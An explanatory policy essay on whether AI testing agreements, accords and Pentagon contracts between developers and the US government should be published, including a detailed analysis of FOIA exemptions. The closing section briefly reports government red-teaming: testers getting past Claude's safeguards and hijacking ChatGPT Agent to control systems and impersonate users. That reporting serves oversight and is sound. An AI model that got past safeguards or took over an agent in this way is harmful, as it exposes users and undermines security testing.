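# Should agreements between AI developers and governments be published in full?

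## What these agreements contain and what publishing them would mean

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sign agreements with governments. Under some of these, a company lets government scientists test a new model before its public release. Under others, it promises to manage its own risks in a particular way, or sells AI to a ministry or an army. Governments have published a few of the agreements in full and announced others in a short press release, and journalists have obtained some through lawsuits and leaks. People disagree about whether the public should be able to read all of them, and can easily misunderstand each other because the agreements differ a good deal and people use "publish" to mean different things.

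### Testing memoranda, voluntary accords and supply contracts

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. An MOU states what two parties intend to do and usually has no legal force. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would receive major new models from each company before release (known as pre-deployment access) and after it, and the two sides would study together how to measure and reduce risks. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on", as quoted in Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, but NIST published only a press release, not the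 memoranda themselves.

In May 2026 the centre, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, and since autumn 2026 CAISSI), added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say on either occasion whether a court could enforce the agreements. If they are ordinary memoranda, neither side can sue the other, and a developer that stopped sending models would lose little beyond the government's goodwill.

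A voluntary accord is a public promise about a company's own conduct. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed one at the White House on September 29, 2026, and Trump posted the text on Truth Social that night. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies promised to build internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", in effect conceding that no court will enforce it. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remained voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline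 for finishing their work. Publishing a promise does create a small legal risk in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and consumers can hardly be deceived by a promise they never saw.

Supply contracts are legally different. The Center for Global Development's *The Principles on Commercial Transparency in Public Contracts* (2019) defines a contract as a set of promises that the law will enforce, so that the injured party can go to court for a remedy. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. The Pentagon and the company can enforce such a contract against each other, but members of the public generally cannot enforce it, even when a clause exists to protect them. The Intercept's *AI Giants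 Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on the contract papers to show that, as well as supplying software, the companies would brief the military on where AI was heading and comment on its plans for adopting it.

Most of the text in such contracts is probably more routine than that. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzes AI contracts signed by California, Florida and Utah. About 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Military contracts may well look different, but if the proportions are roughly similar, the argument over secrecy concerns a small part of each document.

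### From a bare announcement to full publication

At the lowest level of disclosure, the public knows only that a document exists and that someone else has read it. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that White House officials would share their framework for vetting the most capable AI models before release only with a select group of companies. A bare announcement, like NIST's, gives the parties, the date and the purpose. One step up, a party describes or excerpts its own agreement. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it published a blog post defending an amended Pentagon contract and insisting that the clauses ruled out domestic surveillance. The problem with such a summary is that the party writing it chooses what to include.

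A redacted copy is the actual document with parts blacked out. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the Pentagon contracts in this form. In the February amendment, the government had blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight", so readers know that OpenAI's contract has such a section but not what it contains.

Full publication means releasing the whole signed text, including its annexes and later amendments. New versions of the Pentagon contracts added to the list of what the military was buying, and a White House statement on X added deadlines to the accord two months after Trump posted it. Anyone who had read only the original texts would have missed these important changes.

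When the parties publish nothing, anyone, citizen or not, can still request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), describing them closely enough for staff to find them. The agency has 20 working days to decide, though it can extend that and often runs late. It may withhold what falls under one of the Act's exemptions, but it must release the rest of a document if staff can reasonably separate the two. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court, where the agency must justify what it held back. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without appealing. The Act covers only the government's records, so nobody can use it to demand OpenAI's own copy of a contract. A lawsuit can speed up disclosure without making it complete. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026)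 reports that the government promptly handed over 132 pages after the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued over the White House framework. But *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that officials declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

### Terms, test results and negotiations

Full publication covers the terms of an agreement. Publishing what the parties learn under it, or what they said to each other while drafting it, raises separate questions and arguments.

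A reader with CAISI's complete agreements would learn whether the centre may publish its test results and whether a developer can stop it, but not how any model performed. Developers and private evaluators have separately been disagreeing over the publication of results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap is a serious problem for publishing a test report, but much less of a problem for publishing a clause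 about who may release the report, because the clause contains nothing about how the model works.

Whether to publish negotiations is a harder question. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the September accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Nobody could have learned that from the text Trump posted, and a voter might well want to know it. But drafts can mislead. Two of the documents that The Intercept received indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals of military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. The Open Contracting Partnership campaigns for governments to publish their contracts, but its *Mythbusting Confidentiality in Public Contracting* (2018)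 recommends publishing the final version of a government's case for a purchase and keeping most working drafts confidential.

### The case for publication

Advocates of publication usually begin with accountability to voters. Public contracts commit taxpayers' money, often for years, and the Center for Global Development's working group argued that citizens cannot hold a government to account for terms they cannot read. A testing agreement may cost taxpayers little, but it can also involve government power over who gets to use a model. In September 2026 a coalition of 28 groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to release the White House framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the government would get the first look at the most powerful models and the power to restrict everyone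 else's access, and therefore had a duty to disclose the standards it would apply.

Publication also lets outsiders check claims. Before a report on AI companies' voluntary commitments, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon to ask about its progress on the promises it had signed in July 2023 and February 2024. The institute could ask because it knew what Amazon had promised. Nobody outside could have sent OpenAI such a specific letter about its 2024 memorandum. Still, the institute depended on Amazon for much of the answer.

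*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed its framework in August 2026 to a selected group of firms and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Developers that have not seen the standards cannot prepare for them, while their larger rivals can. The coalition feared that this would entrench the biggest labs.

The last argument is that officials find it harder to do favours in the open. Critics of the White House framework suggested that secrecy might conceal corruption, an allegation that appears in the headline of Hale (2026), *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The general worry has a basis. The Center for Global Development reports that 57% of the foreign bribery cases prosecuted under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention involved bribes to win public contracts. That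 figure covers procurement of every sort, though, and is not evidence of corruption in any AI agreement.

### The case against publication

Some details are dangerous to release. Developers frequently give models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. A clause that gave the location of such a model, or the names of the people with access to it, would help someone trying to steal it. That is a reason to withhold the clause, but a much weaker reason to withhold the rest of the agreement. The Center for Global Development drew the same distinction for defence contracts.

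In *Why are public contracts registers problematic?*, Sanchez-Graells (2015) argued that firms worried about exposing trade secrets may avoid public tenders or write bids that obscure important details, leaving the government to choose with worse information. Sanchez-Graells also warned that published details help cartels, because colluding firms can check whether each of them kept to the deal, and that the resulting overcharges can reach 20% of a contract's value. The Open Contracting Partnership disputes the cartel argument, citing research in which disclosure shortened the life of cartels.

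Publishing an agreement can also make a government lose special terms. *Myths, Challenges, and (Maybe?) a Consensus around Commercial Confidentiality in Government Contracts* (Forstater, 2018) gives the example of drug companies, which may refuse poor countries a discount if richer countries can see the price and ask for it too. An AI developer that offered one government earlier access or a lower price might also worry that other governments would ask for the same.

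Companies can also turn down voluntary agreements altogether. A firm that hands over its models for testing has much less to lose by refusing than one bidding for a paid contract, so a publication rule might leave the government with no agreement at all. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord. That is poor evidence that publicity deters companies, because they may have had other reasons not to sign.

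Finally, publication may make agreements vaguer. Lawyers who know that the press will read every clause may settle on looser language to avoid embarrassing anyone. The September accord was written for the public to read, and critics promptly complained that its wording was vague and broad. But a private version might have been just as vague, as NIST itself advertised the flexibility of CAISI's unpublished agreements.

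The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. The 28 groups accepted that confidentiality or national security might justify withholding some portions. Sanchez-Graells would open complete contract registers to audit bodies, let researchers apply for access and consider releasing the records to everyone after a delay. Forstater noted that even the countries that publish contracts by default, such as Ukraine and Slovakia, exempt some of the firms' financial and technical details. The two sides still disagree about whether publication should be the default and who has to justify an exception. The Center for Global Development would have governments publish unless withholding better serves the public interest, and state the reason for each redaction.

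The Open Contracting Partnership examined ten common arguments for secrecy and found surprisingly little evidence of the predicted harms. The group acknowledges that it is an advocate, but a bigger limitation is that its evidence comes from ordinary government purchasing, where suppliers want the business. Its findings should therefore apply fairly well to the Pentagon's contracts but may apply poorly to a testing memorandum.

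### Verification, trust and bargaining

Both cases rest on predictions about the effects of publishing or withholding a text, and readers can turn these into three questions about any particular agreement.

The text of an agreement lets outsiders check whether the parties' public claims match its terms. To check whether the parties are keeping to those terms, outsiders also need some record of performance, or at least a term definite enough to test. The accord's phrase "robust internal controls" gives them very little to go on, whereas a promise to hire an auditor by December 31 gives them something to ask about on January 1.

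Assessing the effect on trust means finding out whether publication or secrecy changed what people believed about the company and the government, and whether they had good reason to change their minds. More trust is not always better, since publishing the true text of a bad agreement should reduce it. The coalition warned that a confidential framework would erode public trust in the government's oversight of AI, which is a plausible prediction but not a measured effect.

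The hardest question to answer is whether the prospect of publication affected bargaining by changing who signed, what they conceded or how precisely they wrote it down. Nobody can see the agreement that the same parties would have made under the other rule. The closest comparison is between published and unpublished agreements signed by the same company. Britain has published memoranda with several developers whose agreements with CAISI remain unpublished.

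## What American freedom of information law lets the parties withhold

If someone filed a FOIA request for the US Commerce Department's testing agreement with OpenAI, Exemption 4 would matter most to the company. It covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged ...". A company counts as a person. The Department of Justice notes in its guide to the exemption that two appeals courts define trade secrets narrowly, as things like formulas and manufacturing processes. A clause in such an agreement would therefore almost certainly have to qualify under the second category, which means it would have to be commercial, come from the company and be confidential. Lawyers have disputed all three conditions.

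### Food stamps and the word "confidential"

The leading case on confidentiality is the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for the name and address of every shop that accepted food stamps, along with each shop's annual food stamp sales from 2005 to 2010. The department released the names and addresses but withheld the sales figures, and the newspaper sued.

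At that time most courts used a test that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had set in 1974 in National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton. Information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of whoever had supplied it. The trial judge in the Argus Leader case heard two days of evidence about the second kind of harm. Witnesses explained that retailers use models of consumer behaviour to choose sites for new shops, and that a rival's real sales figures make those models more accurate. The judge accepted that release could do some competitive harm, but not that the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to hand over the figures. The department decided not to appeal, but it warned the retailers, and their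 trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, took over the case.

The association won by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the 1974 test had no basis in the words of the Act. When Congress passed it in 1966, "confidential" meant "private" or "secret", as it does now, and dictionaries of the time did not mention competitive harm. Information therefore qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

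Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test was too strict. It had led to long hearings about competition, and it ignored harms that have nothing to do with rivals, such as losing customers. But Breyer would have kept a milder requirement that release cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Without it, he argued in dissent, a tool for examining the relationship between government and business would become unavailable "whenever government and business wish it so". AI testing agreements carry a similar risk, since both sides may prefer secrecy and no third party takes part in the negotiations.

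Still, the ruling probably changed less for testing agreements than for most other records. The D.C. Circuit had already dropped the harm test in 1992 for information that companies give the government voluntarily, and developers hand their models to CAISI voluntarily. The ruling should matter more to companies that must submit information to win a Pentagon contract.

Under the new test, courts also look at whether a company restricts internal access to the information, marks it as confidential and makes people sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the Department of Justice. They want this evidence in a sworn statement with specific facts, and some judges have rejected an agency's own impressions of how an industry treats its data.

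The Supreme Court did not decide whether information can lose its protection if the government never promised to keep it private, because the retailers in the case had received such a promise. Trial courts have since taken different approaches. Judges in Washington, D.C., generally treat the lack of a promise as one factor among several. Other judges have assumed that the company needs a promise and then found that officials had given one, sometimes only by implication.

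Judges agree much more when the agency told the company beforehand that it would, or might, disclose the information. Several have ruled that such information is not confidential. In one 2021 case, a farm loan application had referred to FOIA, and a judge in California read this as a warning to borrowers that the government might release their details. If that reasoning holds, CAISI could largely settle the question of confidentiality before signing anything, by telling every developer that it intends to publish the agreement. A promise of secrecy would instead help to create the legal protection that officials could later cite.

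### Whether release has to do harm

Breyer did not persuade the Court to read a harm requirement into the word "confidential", but Congress had already added one in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. For requests made after June 30 of that year, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by the exemption, or if the law prohibits release. The Argus Leader's request was older, so the justices did not consider this rule.

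Judges then disagreed about what interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019, a trial court in California decided that it protects confidentiality itself. Under that reading, release always does harm because it ends the confidentiality, so the 2016 rule adds nothing. A trial court in Washington, D.C. instead required genuine harm to the company's business that would discourage others from submitting similar information.

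The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York and two neighbouring states, was the first appeals court to choose, in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Charles Seife, a journalism professor, had asked the Food and Drug Administration for records about Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. The agency's reviewers had unanimously advised against approving the drug, but a senior official overrode them. The agency released more than 45,000 pages but blacked out parts of the clinical study reports by the drug's maker, Sarepta.

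The judges agreed with Seife that the law required the agency to show harm to Sarepta's commercial or financial interests, and that losing secrecy was not enough. But they found that the agency had shown such harm. Sarepta had explained how rivals could use the data to take shortcuts in their research, and one of Seife's experts had conceded that the material had a "small incremental value to competitors". Seife's evidence concerned the size of the harm, and a small harm was sufficient.

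Parts of this ruling are discouraging for anyone hoping to use FOIA to get AI safety tests. Judge Denny Chin wrote that the Act has no exception for cases where disclosure would serve public health, so showing that a test report matters to public safety would presumably not help. The case also took more than five and a half years from the request to the ruling, by which time an AI model would probably be obsolete. A request for the terms of an agreement should do better, because a clause about access contains no research that a rival could copy, unlike the data Sarepta had spent years producing.

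The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The act covers the same ground as Exemption 4, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, so officials may not release information that falls under the exemption even if they want to. The 2016 rule allows withholding where the law prohibits release. If the Trade Secrets Act counts as such a law, agencies would never have to show harm under Exemption 4. The Second Circuit did not decide this question, but its reasoning leans against the agencies, since the judges insisted that Congress must have meant the harm requirement to add something.

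### Whether a negotiated term is the company's commercial information

Information must also be commercial to be withheld, and courts have been somewhat stricter with agencies on this requirement. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the information itself must be commercial, and that it is not enough for its release to have commercial consequences. The Justice Department had withheld the names of some of its contractors without explaining in enough detail what made a name commercial. In 2025 the appeals court for the western states took a similar view in Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Labor, and upheld an order to release reports in which federal contractors count their workers by race, sex and job category.

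The closest comparison to a safety promise may be a company's internal compliance programme. In 2021 a New York judge declined to find that information about Volkswagen's programme was commercial, because the government had not shown that it was closely connected to things like sales figures. Other judges have treated compliance records as commercial, and a developer could cite those rulings. Embarrassment is not a ground for withholding, at least according to a 2013 ruling in Washington about companies under investigation. A developer could not keep a clause secret merely because it showed how little the company had promised.

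The phrase "obtained from a person" is a bigger obstacle to secrecy. In the Second Circuit's *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), Bloomberg had asked which banks received emergency loans in April and May 2008, how much they borrowed, for how long and against what collateral. The Federal Reserve argued that the loans matched what the banks had requested, so the details came from the banks. The judges disagreed because a loan does not exist until the lender approves it, and the government cannot obtain information about its own actions from somebody else. They noted that an application form would have been different, because a lender does obtain that from the borrower.

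The Federal Reserve also warned that banks in trouble would hesitate to ask for help if the public could find out. Its argument is very similar to the claim that developers will stop sharing models if their agreements become public. The judges called the Federal Reserve's argument plausible, but refused to let an agency withhold records because it thought secrecy would make its programme work better. They told the Federal Reserve to ask Congress for an exemption. Gorsuch was later more sympathetic, writing that Congress may have wanted to give companies enough assurance to cooperate with federal programmes. But his remark concerned confidentiality, and the ruling that a government's own acts are not "obtained from" anyone still stands.

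An agreement is harder to classify than a loan approval because both sides write it. Most trial judges who have considered jointly negotiated terms have favoured disclosure. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Det. Watch Network v. ICE* (2016), the immigration agency failed to show that the prices and staffing plans in its detention contracts came from the contractors or were confidential. The judge reasoned that the government had negotiated and agreed to those terms rather than merely copying them from a contractor's bid. A Washington judge ruled similarly in 2022 on the terms of Export-Import Bank loan guarantees.

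A 2002 ruling went the other way on royalties that a company paid to use government-owned inventions. The judge accepted that the final rate came out of negotiations with the National Institutes of Health, but held that the company was still the ultimate source of the information. None of these trial rulings binds another judge, and Castellano (2022), a government contracts lawyer, saw the trial courts in Washington, New York and the western states growing further apart on Exemption 4. The outcome can therefore depend on where a requester sues. The Act allows a lawsuit in Washington, in the district where the requester lives or works, or in the district where the agency keeps the records, so a New Yorker could rely directly on the Bloomberg ruling.

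### Classified records, internal deliberations and research agreements

The other exemptions that matter for AI agreements do not depend on the company's business interests. Exemption 1 (5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(1)) covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order to protect national defence or foreign policy. It could apply to parts of an agreement about testing in secure facilities. A developer cannot invoke this exemption because only the government can classify information. Judges tend to defer to officials who invoke it.

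Exemption 5, in section 552(b)(5), covers memoranda and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Its main use is to protect advice and drafts that officials write before making a decision. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that it also protects some commercial information that the government produces before awarding a contract, because otherwise a bidder could learn the government's negotiating position. Exemption 5 does not cover a signed agreement, which is the decision itself, and it is doubtful that it covers letters to and from the company. In Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from tribes pressing their own claims to water as communications within the government, and a developer negotiating its own terms seems to be in much the same position. The Pentagon said it had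 given drafts to The Intercept by mistake. Officials would have a good claim to withhold such a draft if only they had seen it, and a weaker one if they had sent it to OpenAI.

Exemption 3, in section 552(b)(3), covers information that another statute specifically shields from disclosure. As the Second Circuit pointed out, the 2016 harm rule does not require the release of anything under Exemption 3, so an agency that can rely on such a statute never has to explain what harm disclosure would cause. Two of these statutes are important for AI.

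The first concerns CRADAs, which are research agreements between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Section 3710a of Title 15 forbids the release of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the laboratory obtains from its partner, with no time limit. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had the partner supplied them. Exemption 4 usually does not cover measurements that government scientists make themselves, because they are not "obtained from a person", but the laboratory can withhold them under this second rule.

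CAISI does use CRADAs. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced one with a nonprofit whose software lets evaluators work with models and data that must stay confidential. NIST's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda, and signing a memorandum does not make the CRADA rules apply. A developer that wanted to keep CAISI's findings about its models private would therefore have a good reason to ask for a CRADA.

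The other statute concerns other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Under section 4021 of Title 10, nobody can use FOIA to force the release of certain papers that a company submits while seeking an award until five years after the Defense Department receives them. The rule covers the company's proposal and its supporting documents, as well as business plans and technical information submitted in confidence, but not the agreement that the two sides eventually sign.

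### A promise of 30 days' access

Suppose CAISI's agreement with a developer contained this clause: "The developer will give CAISI access to each new frontier model at least 30 days before its release." Suppose also that CAISI blacked it out and a newspaper sued.

CAISI would probably start with Exemption 4, and would have some trouble with every part of it. A judge might well accept that the clause is commercial, since it is about product launches. But if CAISI offers all its partners the same 30 days, the number plainly comes from the government. The developer would have a better case if it had proposed the number itself, and a better one still if it had done so in a separate letter, which CAISI would have obtained from the company in the ordinary sense. NIST has already announced that it gets models before release, so only the length of time would be confidential. If the developer had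 published a similar promise in another country, it could hardly swear that it customarily keeps such terms private.

Harm would be the hardest thing to show. A competitor that learned of the 30 days would know something about how the developer plans its launches, but not when the next model was coming. Exemption 4 would very likely cover an annex that listed the models by name with their planned release dates, because that information comes from the company, companies usually guard it, and a rival could use it to time its own launch. CAISI could withhold the annex and release the clause.

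The remaining exemptions would do little to help CAISI withhold the clause. Exemption 1 would apply only if someone had properly classified the clause, which would be awkward after NIST had publicly described the arrangement. Exemption 5 could protect an email in which officials debated whether to ask for 30 days or 60, but not the number they finally signed. If the agreement were a CRADA, the five-year rule would cover what CAISI found during the 30 days, but not the promise itself, which is not a research result. The CRADA rule on information from the partner uses the same definition as Exemption 4, so it would raise the same difficulty over who supplied the number. If the Pentagon had signed a similar clause in an other transaction agreement, section 4021 would protect the developer's proposal but not the final text.

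The newspaper is therefore likely to win. No court seems to have ruled yet on an AI testing agreement, and Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House framework may produce the first ruling. Until somebody sues, an agency can withhold a clause on a weak legal argument without consequence.

### Trade secret claims over data centres

Developers also make agreements with state and local governments, which FOIA does not cover. Each state has its own records law with some form of trade secret exemption. In October 2026, the journalist Miranda Spivack reported in *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* that AI companies seeking permission to build data centres were pressing officials to invoke these exemptions "at nearly every turn". The companies argue that disclosing details of their plans would tip off competitors.

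Spivack, a longstanding critic of government secrecy, blames part of the trend on the Argus Leader ruling, but overstates the ruling's effect in writing that a company now only has to label information confidential. A label without evidence of actual secrecy does not meet the federal test, and the 2016 harm rule still applies to federal agencies. But a town clerk who receives a letter from a large company's lawyers may not know these rules, or may not have the budget to argue.

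Spivack's account of a Los Angeles bus contract shows that disclosure can depend on whether anyone contests a company's claim of trade secrets. The manufacturer New Flyer had won $500 million of work from the county's transit authority and said it would create more than 50 full-time jobs paying from $11 to nearly $50 an hour. A labour group, Jobs to Move America, asked for records showing whether it had done so. The authority was ready to release them, but New Flyer sued to stop it, claiming trade secrets. The authority did not fight the lawsuit, but the labour group did, for more than 18 months. The records showed that many workers had earned no more than $17 an hour early in the contract, and New Flyer later paid $7 million to settle a fraud complaint without admitting wrongdoing. The group has also been trying to get similar records about a contract worth more than $4 billion for New York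 subway cars. As of October 2026, the judge had not acted on that case since hearing arguments in July 2024.

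## The US testing agreements with AI developers, announced but not published

By December 2026, five companies had signed testing agreements with CAISI, but neither the companies nor the government appears to have published the text of any of them. The government described the agreements in two short press releases and deleted the second within days. The only other public information comes from company statements and news reports that rely on government sources. Nobody outside the parties knows whether the agreements contain anything like a promise of 30 days' access.

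### The memoranda of 2024 and their renegotiation

When NIST announced the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024, it wrote that the institute would "receive access to major new models". Executives at both companies also described testing before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" in a post quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

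Testers who receive a model may not have the time or staff to test it, and someone must decide which models are "major". The memoranda may settle both points, and if so, Clark and Altman summarised them fairly. But the companies had a reason to make the arrangement sound thorough. Campus Technology noted that California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI, and Altman's post stressed that testing should happen "at the national level".

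The memoranda outlasted the administration that signed them, but in revised form. In May 2026 NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither statement gave the date or content of the changes, or identified who had requested them.

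NIST's two press releases give some evidence that the terms of the agreements changed. In 2024 NIST wrote about studying safety risks and ways to reduce them, and planned to work closely with its British counterpart on advice to the companies. In 2026 it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and international competition in AI, and did not use the word "safety". This evidence is weak, because the administration had already dropped that word from the centre's name and could have changed the press release without changing the tests. To find out whether the terms changed, somebody would have to compare the original memoranda with the updated ones, so a FOIA request should ask for both.

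### The deleted announcement

The announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI was posted on Tuesday, May 5, 2026. CAISI took it down that Friday, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Washington Post. Rozen reported the following Monday, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's general website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

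Someone told CAISI's staff to remove the page but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The Post attributed the removal to feeling within the White House, where officials were fighting over who should test AI models. Anthropic had recently built Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that it alarmed national security officials. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Commerce Department opposed it.

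Three new agreements would have strengthened the Commerce Department's claim to the job, so its rivals had a motive to want the announcement gone. That explanation is plausible, but no official has confirmed it. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* mentions that several federal officials had questioned early government access to models because foreign spies might target it. Deleting the page would have done little to address that worry, since the press had already reported the news widely.

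In July 2026 two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that the centre was still evaluating models as it had before the deletion. But the episode is a good argument against relying on announcements, because officials can make one when it suits them and withdraw it without giving a reason. A legal duty to publish would at least have forced somebody to justify the removal.

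### What NIST has disclosed about the terms

The two press releases give more information than one might expect, but not enough for a reader to judge how much each company agreed to.

| Subject | What NIST has disclosed | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Access to "major new models" (2024) | Who decides whether a model is major |
| Timing | Access before and after release | How many days before release a company must hand over a model |
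| Safeguards | Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards | Whether they have to, and whether testers also get the version that the public will use |
| Testers | Evaluators from across government may take part, and some testing can be classified | Which agencies may see a model, and what they may do with the results |
| Bad results | Feedback to the company | Whether the company must respond or delay the release |
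| Publication | A total of more than 40 evaluations | Who may publish findings, and whether a company can block them |
| Exit | Nothing | How either side can leave, and what happens to the models and data that testers already hold |

NIST did publish a template of a related agreement, which members sign to join a consortium it set up in 2023 for outside organisations to work on AI safety research. This is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), whereas OpenAI and the other developers signed memoranda. Any organisation with useful expertise, products, data or models can sign it, and the template does not show what any developer accepted in private. NIST has since taken "Safety" out of the consortium's name but still requires members to sign a CRADA.

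The template is still useful as a checklist. An agreement of this type normally sets out what each side contributes, how it must treat the other's confidential information, who owns any inventions, when the parties may publish results and how a member can withdraw. The public record on testing lacks the clauses on publication and withdrawal. NIST evidently sees no harm in publishing the standard wording, but it could reasonably object that a negotiated agreement, unlike a standard form, might reveal something about a particular company.

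### Checking a claim of government testing

If a developer advertises that the government tested its latest model before release, an outsider can confirm that the developer has an agreement with CAISI and that CAISI tests models. Almost everything else in the claim depends on the company's word.

The figure of 40 evaluations may include tests before release, assessments after release and other research, since NIST gave it directly after describing all three. NIST did not list the models, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular one was evaluated would have to ask CAISI or the developer.

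Even a true claim of testing could mean several things. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so the testers may have examined an earlier version. Testing a version without safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it shows little about whether an ordinary user could get the released product to do the same. NIST also describes the tests as mainly about national security, so a model could do well in them and still give dangerous medical advice. The tests may not have been very thorough, either. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

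According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites on a user's behalf, helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. If OpenAI had disclosed only that CAISI had access before release, many readers would have assumed that the government had finished its security testing by launch day.

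Publishing the terms would settle some of these questions. A notice period would show whether testers had two days or two months. Its length is hardly sensitive in principle, because President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a separate framework with voluntary access up to 30 days before release. A clause on versions would show whether the developer had to send the final model, or at least tell CAISI about later changes.

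The most important part of the agreements to publish is probably what they require after bad test results, even if they require nothing. Nobody at the companies or in the federal government has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, as Transformer pointed out, and NIST's phrase "voluntary product improvements" suggests that the agreements do not create one. Many people are likely to take "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government", so they should know if the agreements allow a developer to release a model whatever the testers find.

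Readers would still need some record of whether the parties kept to the terms. After a model launches, for example, CAISI could publish the date it received that model.

### Who reported the results

The government did publish some test results at first. In late 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart released joint technical reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known techniques. So either the original memoranda allowed the government to publish critical findings, or the companies agreed to it each time.

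By September 2025 the companies were doing most of the reporting. OpenAI described two weaknesses that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using in a session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses useless. Then it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

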